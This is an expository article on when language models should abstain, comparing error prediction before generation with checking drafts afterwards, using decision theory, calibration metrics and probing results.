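# Abstaining on predicted errors or on detected errors in language models

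## Abstention and the two moments at which it can be decided

Abstention means giving no answer to a question, for example by replying "I don't know". A language model will answer nearly any question, and its wrong answers, which researchers call hallucinations, read as fluently as its right ones. Ideally, a system would abstain on exactly the questions it would get wrong. Nobody has built such a system, so designers estimate how likely an answer is to be right, either before the model has written anything or after.

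*Know Your Limits*, a research survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, lists three grounds for abstention: the question, the model's knowledge, and human values. Any model, however capable, should abstain on an unanswerable question, such as one that leaves out essential context. A model should refuse a harmful request even if it would answer correctly. Abstention on likely errors concerns the model's knowledge, meaning answerable and harmless questions that a particular model will probably get wrong. The three kinds of abstention may share some internal mechanisms. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) located, in two small models, an internal direction of activity that controls abstention for each ground, and found that the directions partly overlap.

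### One question, two routes

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a leading open-source model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors. The model was told to reply with a day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Permission to abstain did not prevent these errors, so suppose a designer adds a mechanism that decides when the model should abstain.

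The first option is pre-generation prediction, in which the system estimates the chance that a date will be right before the model writes it. The simplest way to get this estimate is to ask the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) uses a prompt that requests a likelihood of success from 0 to 100% and forbids any attempt at a solution. Suppose the designer has set the threshold, the confidence below which the system abstains, at 50%. If the model returns 15%, the system replies "I don't know" without generating a date. The estimate can also come from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations.

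On the other route, the model first writes a draft answer, "03-07", that the user does not see. A second prompt from *Beyond Calibration* then presents the question and the draft and requests the probability that the draft is correct, again without asking for a new answer. If the model returns 20%, the system withholds the date. The user gets the same "I don't know" as before, but the estimate now assesses a specific answer. Having a draft also makes other post-generation checks possible. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, draw ten extra answers to each question, group them by meaning, and in one of their methods treat a wide spread over the groups as low confidence, as when three attempts give three different birthdays.

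Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two estimates as two different probabilities:

- before: P(correct | question)
- after: P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

If a model would get a question right on three attempts out of ten, the best possible prediction before the model answers is a 30% chance of being right on each attempt. A perfect check of an answer would give 100% to the three right answers and 0% to the seven wrong ones.

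Deciding after the response is written also takes longer. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) timed both methods on mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. An estimate from the question alone took 25 to 44 milliseconds on average. An estimate from the finished response took 58 to 230 seconds, nearly all of it for writing the solution. A birthday is much shorter than a competition solution, so deciding early would save little time on a question that asks for one.

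### Estimated errors and observed errors

The second route usually estimates whether there is an error, as the first does, rather than observing one. In the example, the 20% is an estimate just as the 15% was, and neither drew on Kalai's actual birthday. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues more generally that agreement between samples and judgements by a second model both measure the internal states of models, not correspondence with the truth. If training has fixed one wrong date firmly in a model, its samples will all agree on that date. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) provides some experimental support for this concern. It found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that having a model verify its own work brought little gain on any of the tasks.

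An error is observed only when something other than a model's opinion shows that the answer is wrong, such as a birth record for a date of birth, a test for a program, or a proof checker for a theorem. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such tools can often verify answers exactly in code and mathematics.

A tool's verdict covers only what the tool checked. A failed test shows that a program is wrong on one input, provided the test is correct, but passing a test doesn't show that the program is right on other inputs. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a subtler gap in a scheme that uses Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Lean's kernel checks the proof, but the language model wrote the statement to be proved, so a valid proof of the wrong statement would pass. The check of the proof is exact, but any judgment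 about whether it answers the original question may still be an estimate.

For most factual questions, no reference answer is available when the question is asked. A "detected error" is then an answer with a low estimated probability of being correct, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

### Coverage, risk and the threshold

Both routes compare a number with a cut-off, so the same two measures apply to both. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 8 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its risk is 10%. The measures come from older work on classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into fixed categories, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines them formally.

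Coverage (the share of questions a system answers) and accuracy on those answers mean little separately. Zhang and colleagues compare a system that answers 80% of questions and gets 90% of those right with an imaginary one that answers only 5% and gets 99% of those right. Counted over all questions, the second system makes far fewer errors (0.05% against 8%) but also gives far fewer correct answers (about 5% against 72%). These figures don't show which system abstains better. The first might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so a fair comparison has to hold coverage fixed.

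An invented example illustrates the remaining measures. A model drafts answers to ten questions and gets six right. Three methods each assign a confidence to every draft.

| Question | Draft answer | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 95% | 99% | 60% |
| 2 | right | 90% | 98% | 60% |
| 3 | right | 85% | 97% | 60% |
| 4 | wrong | 80% | 93% | 60% |
| 5 | right | 70% | 96% | 60% |
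| 6 | right | 60% | 95% | 60% |
| 7 | wrong | 50% | 92% | 60% |
| 8 | right | 40% | 94% | 60% |
| 9 | wrong | 20% | 91% | 60% |
| 10 | wrong | 10% | 90% | 60% |

With score A and a threshold of 85%, the system gives three answers, all correct, so coverage is 30% and risk is zero. At a threshold of 60%, it gives six answers, one of them wrong, and the risk is 17%. At 40%, it gives eight answers, two of them wrong, and the risk is 25%. With no threshold, it gives all ten answers and the risk is 40%. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold produces the risk-coverage curve. Changing the threshold only moves the system along this curve, and the best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Lowering the curve requires a better score or a better model. Averaged over the ten possible levels of coverage, the risk is 0.19 with score A and 0.11 with score B. This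 average approximates the area under the curve, and lower is better.

Real curves can be more favourable than this one. An image classifier in Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments mislabelled about 6.5% of pictures when it had to label all of them. With a threshold chosen to keep risk under 1%, it labelled 79% of the test pictures and was wrong on 0.9% of those.

### Calibration and discrimination

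A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is agreement between the stated probability and the actual frequency of being right: of all the answers that get 70%, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure of the gap is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

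ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. For example, score A's ten answers can be split into two bins of five. The five with the highest confidence average 84%, and four of them (80%) are right. The other five average 36%, and two (40%) are right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 4 points in each bin, so the ECE is 0.04, which is low.

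Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Score A ranks the right answer higher in 20 of them, so its AUROC is 0.83.

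Score B ranks the right answer above the wrong one in all 24 pairs, so its ranking is perfect. Its calibration is very poor, because it averages 94.5% confidence on answers of which 60% are right. Its ECE is 0.375 with the same two bins of five, and would be 0.345 with a single bin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that ECE depends on such choices, which researchers rarely justify. A designer who read score B as a probability and set the threshold at 50% would withhold nothing and get a risk of 40%. A designer with some already marked answers would find that a threshold of 94% gives six right answers and no wrong ones. As Geifman and El-Yaniv observe, ranking is enough for deciding which answers to withhold. Calibration matters when somebody reads the score as a probability or has to set the threshold without marked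 examples.

Score C has the opposite fault. It is 60% for every answer, and 60% of the answers are right, so its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it gives no help in choosing what to withhold. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same constant score to make this point. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a system can abstain well. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), combines calibration and ranking, and it can also mislead. It is 0.16 for A, 0.24 for C and 0.34 for B, so B has the worst Brier score even though it ranks the answers perfectly.

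Something close to Score B occurs in practice. Ni and colleagues asked a version of Qwen3-8B with extra mathematical training to state its confidence on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Its stated confidence averaged 96%, but its accuracy was 43%. The ECE was 0.498 and the AUROC was 0.877, counting only responses with a usable confidence figure. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same combination of strong discrimination and poor calibration in several model families. Outsiders often cannot check the calibration of widely used models, at least from the published documents. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined the reports for nine model families and found no calibration results.

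Published AUROC values on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, according to Yona and colleagues. They simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and measured what share of its correct answers it would have to discard to reduce the risk to 5%. The share was 52% at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. With scores of the usual quality, a strict risk target therefore causes a lot of over-abstention, which means declining questions the model would have answered correctly.

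### Three designs for a rejector

Research on classifiers that may decline to answer began well before language models. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues survey it in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). They use "predictor" for the part that answers and "rejector" for the part that decides whether to answer, and they distinguish three ways of connecting the two.

A separate rejector decides whether to abstain from the input alone, so the predictor never runs on rejected inputs. This saves computation, and a designer can add such a rejector to any existing predictor. However, the rejector cannot learn from the predictor's output. It does well at spotting inputs unlike anything in the training data, but for inputs that look familiar but are hard, it would have to replicate the predictor's behaviour without access to the predictor. Hendrickx and colleagues found only a handful of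 attempts at this.

A dependent rejector computes a confidence from the predictor's output and abstains if that confidence is below the threshold. It can catch the familiar but hard cases, but the quality of the confidence measure limits how well it does so. The integrated design uses a single model that learns to answer and to abstain together, with "no answer" as one of its possible outputs.

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) sorts much the same material by when abstention is decided: before the predicting algorithm runs (a separate rejector), after it runs (a dependent rejector), or within it (an integrated design). The paper covers classifiers and excludes text generators, but the scheme also applies to language models. Pre-generation prediction corresponds to the separate rejector, and post-generation checking corresponds to the dependent rejector. Zhang and colleagues call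 post-generation checking "selective answering" when a separate confidence score determines whether to withhold the draft. The integrated design corresponds to abstention training, in which the model itself learns when to write "I don't know".

Pre-generation prediction matches the survey's separate rejector only loosely. The survey defines a separate rejector as one that shares no information with the predictor, but pre-generation predictions for language models often come from the model that would answer, either because someone asks it or because a probe reads its activations. Such a prediction is made without the answer but can draw on the model that would produce it. The survey's objection to separate rejectors is therefore weaker here, though experiments are needed to determine how much weaker.

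The designs also differ in how easily an operator can adjust how cautious the system is. If the system uses a separate confidence score, computed before or after the draft, the operator only has to change the threshold, so the same model can serve a hospital that needs caution and a casual quiz that doesn't. A model trained to abstain typically offers only one trade-off between risk and coverage, and changing it can require retraining.

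## What seeing the answer is worth

Once an operator has decided how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, a short formula gives the threshold for abstaining. The same comparison sets the most time or money a system should spend on drafting an answer before deciding whether to release it.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer scores −c, and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

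p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c

Abstaining scores 0, so the system should answer when this expression is at least 0, which means when

p ≥ c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 0.5 for c = 1, 0.75 for c = 3 and 0.9 for c = 9. If c = 0, a wrong answer scores no worse than silence, so the system should always guess. If c = 3 and four answers each have a 75% chance of being right, on average three are right and one is wrong. Withholding all four avoids losing 3 points on the wrong answer but gives up 1 point on each of the three right ones, so answering and withholding have the same average score.

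The rule is named after the engineer C. K. Chow. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trace the idea to Chow's 1957 paper on character-reading machines. His better-known *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimal rule and how error and rejection rates depend on each other. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the rule in the form that classifier research still uses, which rejects an input if the probability of its most probable class is below a threshold t, set by the relative costs of error and rejection.

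Classifier papers usually assign a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to an error and ε to abstaining. The system then answers when its chance of error, 1 − p, is at most ε. This is the same rule with ε = 1/(1 + c), so c = 3 corresponds to ε = 0.25. With two classes, a guess is right half the time, so Hendrickx and colleagues note that ε must be below 0.5 for the classifier ever to gain by abstaining. On open questions, a guess can be right much less often. A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, so even a penalty of c = 0.1, which requires p to be at least 0.09, is enough to rule it out.

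Chow also showed that the error rate follows directly from the rejection rate. Suppose a system raises its threshold slightly and withholds answers to another 10% of questions, each with a probability of about 0.8 of being correct. About a fifth of those answers would have been wrong, so the error rate over all questions falls by about 2 percentage points. An operator could trace the whole risk-coverage curve this way without marking any answers, but only if the probabilities are accurate.

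### Targets instead of penalties

Many operators cannot say how many right answers one error is worth, but they can more easily set a limit, such as allowing at most 5% of answers to be wrong or requiring the system to answer at least 80% of questions. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) compares three versions of the problem.

| Version | The designer sets | The best system has |
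|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | ε, the cost of abstaining | the lowest expected cost, counting errors and abstentions |
| Bounded-improvement | λ, the highest risk allowed | the greatest coverage with risk ≤ λ |
| Bounded-abstention, or bounded-coverage | ω, the lowest coverage allowed | the lowest risk with coverage ≥ ω |

They proved that all three versions have a solution of the same form. Let r(x) be the chance that the answer to question x is wrong. The system answers if r(x) is below some number α, abstains if r(x) is above α, and may have to randomise if r(x) equals α. The versions differ only in how α is found. In the cost-based version, α is ε. In the versions with a target for risk or coverage, α depends on the target and on how many easy and hard questions there are.

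Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 50 easy questions correctly and a 75% chance on each of 50 harder ones, and the operator allows a risk of 10%. If the system answers only the easy questions, its risk is 5%, which leaves room for some harder ones. If it answers all the easy questions and a random third of the harder ones, it gives about 67 answers with 6.7 expected errors, which is a risk of 10%. The cut-off α for a single question is therefore a 25% chance of error, much looser than the 10% target for the average. If the operator instead demands 80% coverage, the system answers all the easy questions and 30 of the harder ones, and the risk is 12.5%. With a penalty of c = 3, the harder questions are exactly at the threshold, so the expected score is the same however many of them the system answers.

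With a coverage target, an operator can set the threshold using questions without known answers, as long as the model wasn't trained on them. Geifman and El-Yaniv set a threshold for an ordinary image classifier using its own training images, aiming for 75% coverage, and got 64% on test images. They recommend using a separate unlabelled sample instead. By their bound, a sample of 1,000 keeps coverage within about 4 percentage points of the target with 95% probability. For a risk target, the operator needs marked answers, unless they trust the probabilities.

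### Two probabilities for one question

Chow's rule works with any probability of being right, and a system that drafts its answers has two: p(x) for question x before a draft exists, and q(x, a) once draft a is in view. If the model writes draft a with probability π(a | x), the law of total probability gives

p(x) = Σ π(a | x) × q(x, a)

where the sum runs over all the drafts the model might write. For each question, then, q averages to p.

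Suppose a model that is asked for a date writes "4 March" on two attempts out of three and "9 October" on the third. An observer thinks 4 March has an 80% chance of being right and 9 October a 20% chance. Before seeing a draft, the observer should expect a right answer with probability 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Seeing the draft changes this estimate to 0.8 or 0.2, but the average is still 0.6. A lemma in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) gives the general result that a more informative signal spreads beliefs further apart around the same mean.

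The identity holds for true probabilities, so it is a useful test of estimated ones. If a model predicts a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, but its checks of many drafts for that question give an average of 85%, then the prediction or the checks must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer.

### Why an ideal decision-maker never loses

An ideal decision-maker who believes that an answer is right with probability t gives it if t reaches the threshold and otherwise abstains. The expected score is

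V(t) = max(0, (1 + c)t − c)

The graph of V is flat at zero up to the threshold and then rises in a straight line. It is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never dips below it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average:

Σ π(a | x) × V(q(x, a)) ≥ V(p(x))

The left side is the expected score for deciding after seeing the draft, and the right side is the expected score for deciding before. So the ideal decision-maker never lowers its expected score by looking at the draft, leaving aside the resources needed to produce it.

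In the example with two dates and c = 3, a decision-maker who sees only the question has p = 0.6, so they abstain and score 0. One who also sees the draft answer releases it if it is 4 March, for an expected 0.2 points, and withholds it if it is 9 October. The draft is 4 March two times out of three, so seeing it gains an average of 0.13 points per question.

The inequality also follows without algebra. Someone who has seen the draft can still disregard it and decide as before, so the best available score cannot fall. Seeing the draft raises that score only if some possible draft would change the decision. If q ends up on the same side of the threshold for every possible draft, the score stays the same, because V is a straight line on each side.

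This is a special case of a result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967: an agent with coherent preferences always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

### Blackwell's theorem

The inequality above assumes one way of scoring. The statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is better than another for everyone, whatever their stakes. In this theory, an "experiment" is any observation whose result depends, perhaps noisily, on an unknown state of the world, which here is whether the model's answer is right. One experiment is a "garbling" of another if someone could imitate its results by deleting parts of the other's results or adding noise to them.

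The theorem, as stated in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that three conditions are equivalent:

- Experiment B is a garbling of experiment A.
- Every strategy available to someone who sees B is also available to someone who sees A.
- Every decision-maker who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule does at least as well with A as with B, whatever their prior beliefs and losses.

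The question alone is a garbling of the pair (question, draft), because deleting the draft from the pair leaves the question. Seeing the draft therefore cannot make an ideal decision-maker do worse at any penalty c, even if some errors are penalized more than others.

The proof with V follows the same steps as the original in Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), which showed that if B is a garbling of A, the beliefs people hold after A average out to the beliefs they would hold after B, and then applied the convexity argument. The paper proved the converse, that a universally preferred experiment can always be degraded into the other one, only for two possible states. That is enough here because an answer is either right or wrong.

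Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked in Blackwell's sense. For example, a probe reads a model's activations before the answer exists, while a second model checks the finished text without access to the activations. Usually neither signal is a garbling of the other, so which one is better depends on the user.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and compare two signals. A failure detector marks 25 questions as certain failures, and each of the other 75 has an 80% chance of being right. A success detector marks 20 questions as certain successes, and each of the other 80 has a 50% chance of being right. When the penalty for a wrong answer is c = 1, the failure detector earns 45 points at best and the success detector earns 20. At c = 3, the failure detector earns 15 at best and the success detector still earns 20, even though the failure detector has the higher AUROC (0.81 against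 0.67). So an experiment in which post-generation checks beat predictions on AUROC doesn't show which of them an operator should use when the penalty is high.

### When the draft contains nothing new

Language models usually choose each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, but under deterministic decoding they take the most probable token at every step, so the same question always produces the same draft. The draft is then a function of the question, a = g(x). Someone who knew the question and the model's weights and had unlimited computing power could work out the draft before the model wrote it. For that observer, p(x) and q(x, g(x)) are equal, and reading the draft adds no information. The observer might still not know the right answer, since they could predict that a model will write "3 July" without knowing when Adam Tauman Kalai was born.

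With random sampling, even an observer with unlimited computing power can't predict which of several possible drafts will appear, so seeing the draft gives the observer new information, as in the example with the two dates.

Drafts can be valuable even under deterministic decoding because computing power is limited. In classical information theory, the "data processing inequality" states that no transformation of data can increase the information they carry about something else. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) instead counts only the information that a predictor from a restricted family can extract. For example, an encrypted message may contain an enemy's plans, but an eavesdropper can use them only after decrypting it. Decryption greatly increases the usable information even though it adds none in the classical sense, so the inequality no longer holds.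 *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a different measure for observers with limited computing power and likewise finds that computation can create information for them.

Suppose someone asks a model for the prime factors of 8,051. A quick estimate, from the question alone, of whether the model will be right mostly reflects how well it factors four-digit numbers in general. Once the model has drafted "83 × 97", multiplying the two numbers and confirming that both are prime is enough to check the answer. The question already determined the factors, but finding them took a search, and the draft contains the result.

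On this account, the value of a deterministic draft comes from the computation the model did to write it. Seeing the draft should therefore help a lot when answers are hard to find but easy to check, and only a little when checking takes the same knowledge as answering. Birthdays are an example of the second case, because a model that doesn't remember the date has little to compare "3 July" with. A birth register would help, but it adds information from outside the model, so the argument about deterministic decoding doesn't cover it.

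*Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about usable information for transformed inputs in general, and notes that the predictor must be able to ignore side information. The argument that seeing the answer cannot hurt also relies on this condition. A model does not meet it if a fluent draft sways the model whether or not the draft is good evidence.

### A hundred questions

The following numerical example involves a check that makes mistakes. A model faces 100 questions and has a 60% chance of answering each correctly. The penalty for a wrong answer is c = 3, so the threshold for answering is 0.75. Even a perfectly calibrated prediction is 0.6 for every question, so a system that uses prediction alone abstains on all of them. It scores 0, which is better than the 60 − 3 × 40 = −60 it would score by answering them all.

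Now the system drafts every answer and runs a check that accepts 80% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones. It accepts 48 of the 60 right drafts and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so releasing the accepted drafts scores 48 − 3 × 8 = +24. The chance of being right is 48/56 = 86% for an accepted draft, which is above the threshold, and 12/44 = 27% for a rejected one, which is well below it. The weighted average of the two is still 60%, the share of all drafts that are right.

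The system wrote 100 drafts to gain 24 points. Checking is therefore worthwhile if writing and checking a draft costs less than 0.24 points are worth to the operator, which is 24 cents if a right answer is worth a dollar. A perfect check would release all 60 right answers and nothing else, so on these questions it is never worthwhile to spend more than the value of 0.60 points per draft.

A more lenient check accepts 95% of right drafts and 90% of wrong ones, or 57 right and 36 wrong. If the system releases every draft the check accepts, it scores 57 − 3 × 36 = −51, which is a little better than answering everything and far worse than abstaining without seeing the drafts. Extra information helps only if the system weighs it correctly, and here the loss comes from giving the check too much weight, not from seeing the drafts. Acceptance raises the probability of being right from 60% to only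 61%. That is still below 75%, so an ideal decision-maker would abstain as before and score 0.

The right weight depends on the penalty as well as the check. The table gives the scores at three penalties.

| Penalty c | Threshold | Best score without a check | Releasing what the 80/20 check accepts | Releasing what the 95/90 check accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +20 | +40 | +21 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | +24 | −51 |
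| 9 | 0.90 | 0 | −24 | −267 |

Even the lenient check gains a point at c = 1, because the few drafts it rejects are more often wrong than right. At c = 9, a system that answers whenever the better check accepts a draft loses points, because 86% of the accepted drafts are right and the threshold is 90%.

In general, suppose a check accepts a share h of right drafts and a share f of wrong ones. Releasing accepted drafts is worthwhile if the right ones gain at least as much as the wrong ones lose, p × h ≥ c × (1 − p) × f, or

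h / f ≥ c(1 − p) / p

In the example, the right side is 2, and the ratio h/f is 4 for the better check and 1.06 for the lenient one. The condition also contains p, so the estimate made from the question still matters once there is a draft. On questions with a 20% chance and the same penalty, a check would need a ratio of at least 12, and a draft that the better check accepts would be right only half the time. On questions with a 95% chance, a draft that the better check rejects still has an 83% chance of being right, so the system should release it anyway. At c = 3, this check can improve decisions only where p is between about 0.43 and 0.92. The system can skip the check outside that range, so a prediction that takes little compute could help decide which questions to check.

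### Overreacting and underreacting

The loss of 51 points is an example of what economists call overreaction, where a decision-maker's belief moves further from its starting point than the evidence warrants. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, works through a case with the same structure as Chow's rule. An action yields +20 in one state and −30 in another, and doing nothing yields 0, so c = 1.5 and the threshold is 0.6. The decision-maker starts at 50%. A weakly favourable signal should raise that to 56%, which is still below the threshold. A decision-maker who overreacts and moves to 62.5% acts, and loses 1.9 on average each time the signal appears. For any decision-maker who overreacts, there are problems in which the loss from information is arbitrarily large.

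Underreaction is safer. Whitmeyer cites earlier proofs that a decision-maker whose belief always stops between the starting point and the correct posterior never does worse than with no information. Underreaction can still cause missed opportunities, because the system abstains too often. In the 100-question example, a system that moved only halfway from 60% to 86% after an acceptance would stop at 73%, just under the threshold. It would abstain on every question and miss the 24 points, but it would also abstain after an acceptance by the lenient check and avoid losing 51.

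Underreaction can also make a better signal worth less than a poorer one, though never less than nothing. Whitmeyer describes a decision-maker who always moves only halfway to the correct belief and who gains less from a three-valued signal than from a coarser two-valued one, because after a moderately favourable result the halved update leads them not to act. He proves that, among all rules that distort correct beliefs in a consistent way, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts and, in some problem, strictly helps.

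A system that treats a model's verbal confidence as a probability may rely on it too much. Ni and colleagues tested the mathematical version of Qwen3-8B and found that its confidence averaged 96% while its accuracy was 43%. At c = 3, the system would release most of that model's drafts.

The problem also arises outside language models. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Hendrickx and colleagues also advise against applying the rule directly to estimated scores. They prefer to choose the threshold using the costs and the measured shares of right and wrong predictions that pass at each possible threshold. For the lenient check, this means running it on questions with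 known answers and counting the right and wrong drafts it accepts. An operator who counted 57 right and 36 wrong would know not to release the accepted drafts at c = 3, even if the check gave them high confidence scores.

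## Predicting an error from the question alone

There are four main ways to estimate p(x), the chance that the model will answer question x correctly, before it drafts an answer: ask the model, train the model to output the number, train a separate program on the text of questions, or train a probe on the model's activations. Asking takes no preparation, but the other three need a set of questions with graded answers from the model.

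### Asking the model in advance

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to state, as a percentage and nothing else, how confident they were that they could answer a given question correctly. On TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions, these percentages had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.64, so they barely separated the questions a model would get right from those it would get wrong. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) made a similar request of five small models on three other sets of questions and got AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.61.

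There are exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six models, reached 0.913 on short arithmetic problems such as 531 × 955, perhaps because the size of the numbers shows how hard a problem will be.

### P(IK), a trained prediction

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's models to predict their own success. They called the output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, to distinguish it from P(True), the probability that an answer already written is correct. For each question, they drew 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They added a value head, a small extra output that returns one number at the end of the question, and trained it together with the rest of the model on these labels. The ideal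 output for this question is 20/30, or 67%, which is an estimate of p(x).

The name P(IK) is a little misleading, according to a footnote in the paper. If someone asks for any composite number up to 100, a model that picks numbers in that range at random will be right about 75% of the time, so its correct P(IK) is about 75% regardless of whether it can distinguish composite numbers from primes.

The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for a model with 52 billion parameters, trained either on TriviaQA alone or on the first four tasks together. Neither version was trained on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

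| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia therefore carried over very well to arithmetic and poorly to story completion. Calibration carried over worse than ranking. P(IK) was well calibrated on trivia but mostly too low elsewhere, and on story completion it was low for almost every question. Its Brier score there was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would have scored. An operator who used the trivia threshold on story completion would have withheld many right answers.

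P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although training used only bare questions. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Hints for GSM8K problems raised it too, and longer hints raised it more. Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised it, but less than good hints did, and hints copied from unrelated problems lowered it. So P(IK) reflects the chance of success given the whole prompt, which is useful for a system that looks up documents before it answers.

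### Assessors and linear probes

An assessor is a separate program that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, using only the question's text. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built theirs from an OpenAI embedding model, which turns each question into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. They trained a classifier on these numbers, labeling each question by whether a particular language model had answered it correctly. An assessor never runs the language model or uses its activations, so an operator can build one for a model available only through an interface.

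Their main method was a linear probe. The language model reads the question, and the researchers record its activations at the last token, before it writes anything. The model then answers with deterministic decoding, and a program marks the answer. For one layer of the model, let μ_right be the average activation over the questions it got right and μ_wrong the average over those it got wrong. The probe is the difference between the two:

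w = μ_right − μ_wrong

To score a new question with activation h, one measures how far h lies along this direction from the midpoint m between the averages:

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

For example, suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, with averages (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question with activation (2.6, 5) scores 0.6, which puts it on the side of the right answers. Its second number doesn't affect the score because both averages have the same second number. The score is a distance with no upper limit, so it needs calibration before anyone can read it as a probability.

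The six models had 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose the best layer and other TriviaQA questions to train the probe. In most models the AUROC stopped improving about halfway through the layers. They then applied the same direction, without retraining, to GSM8K and to questions about people's birth years, the countries of cities, short sums and Olympic gold medals. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, and its last column gives the probe's range across all six models. Both the assessor and the probe were trained only on TriviaQA.

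| Questions | Stated percentage | Assessor | Probe | Probe, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.580 | 0.759 | 0.826 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Notable People | 0.594 | 0.583 | 0.708 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Cities | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.880 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Short sums | 0.913 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Medals | 0.665 | 0.568 | 0.770 | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8K | 0.598 | 0.573 | 0.499 | 0.50–0.60 |

On questions other than trivia, the probe was the best of the three methods for nearly every model, except on GSM8K, where none of them worked. The probe did well on short sums but could not predict success on word problems, although the paper describes the GSM8K failure as one of arithmetic.

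About 160 labeled questions were enough for the probe to learn a robust direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full 48,540. Directions learned from the narrower datasets were less reliable. Most of them were nearly orthogonal to each other, which suggests that each partly reflected features of its own dataset. TriviaQA's variety probably protects against this.

A probe can rank new questions well even when its old threshold no longer works. For Ministral 8B, one of the smaller models, the trivia probe ranked the Cities questions with an AUROC of 0.840. But with a threshold chosen on TriviaQA, it classified only half of them correctly, compared with 77% for a probe trained on Cities. An operator who uses a probe on a new kind of question needs at least some labeled examples to reset the threshold.

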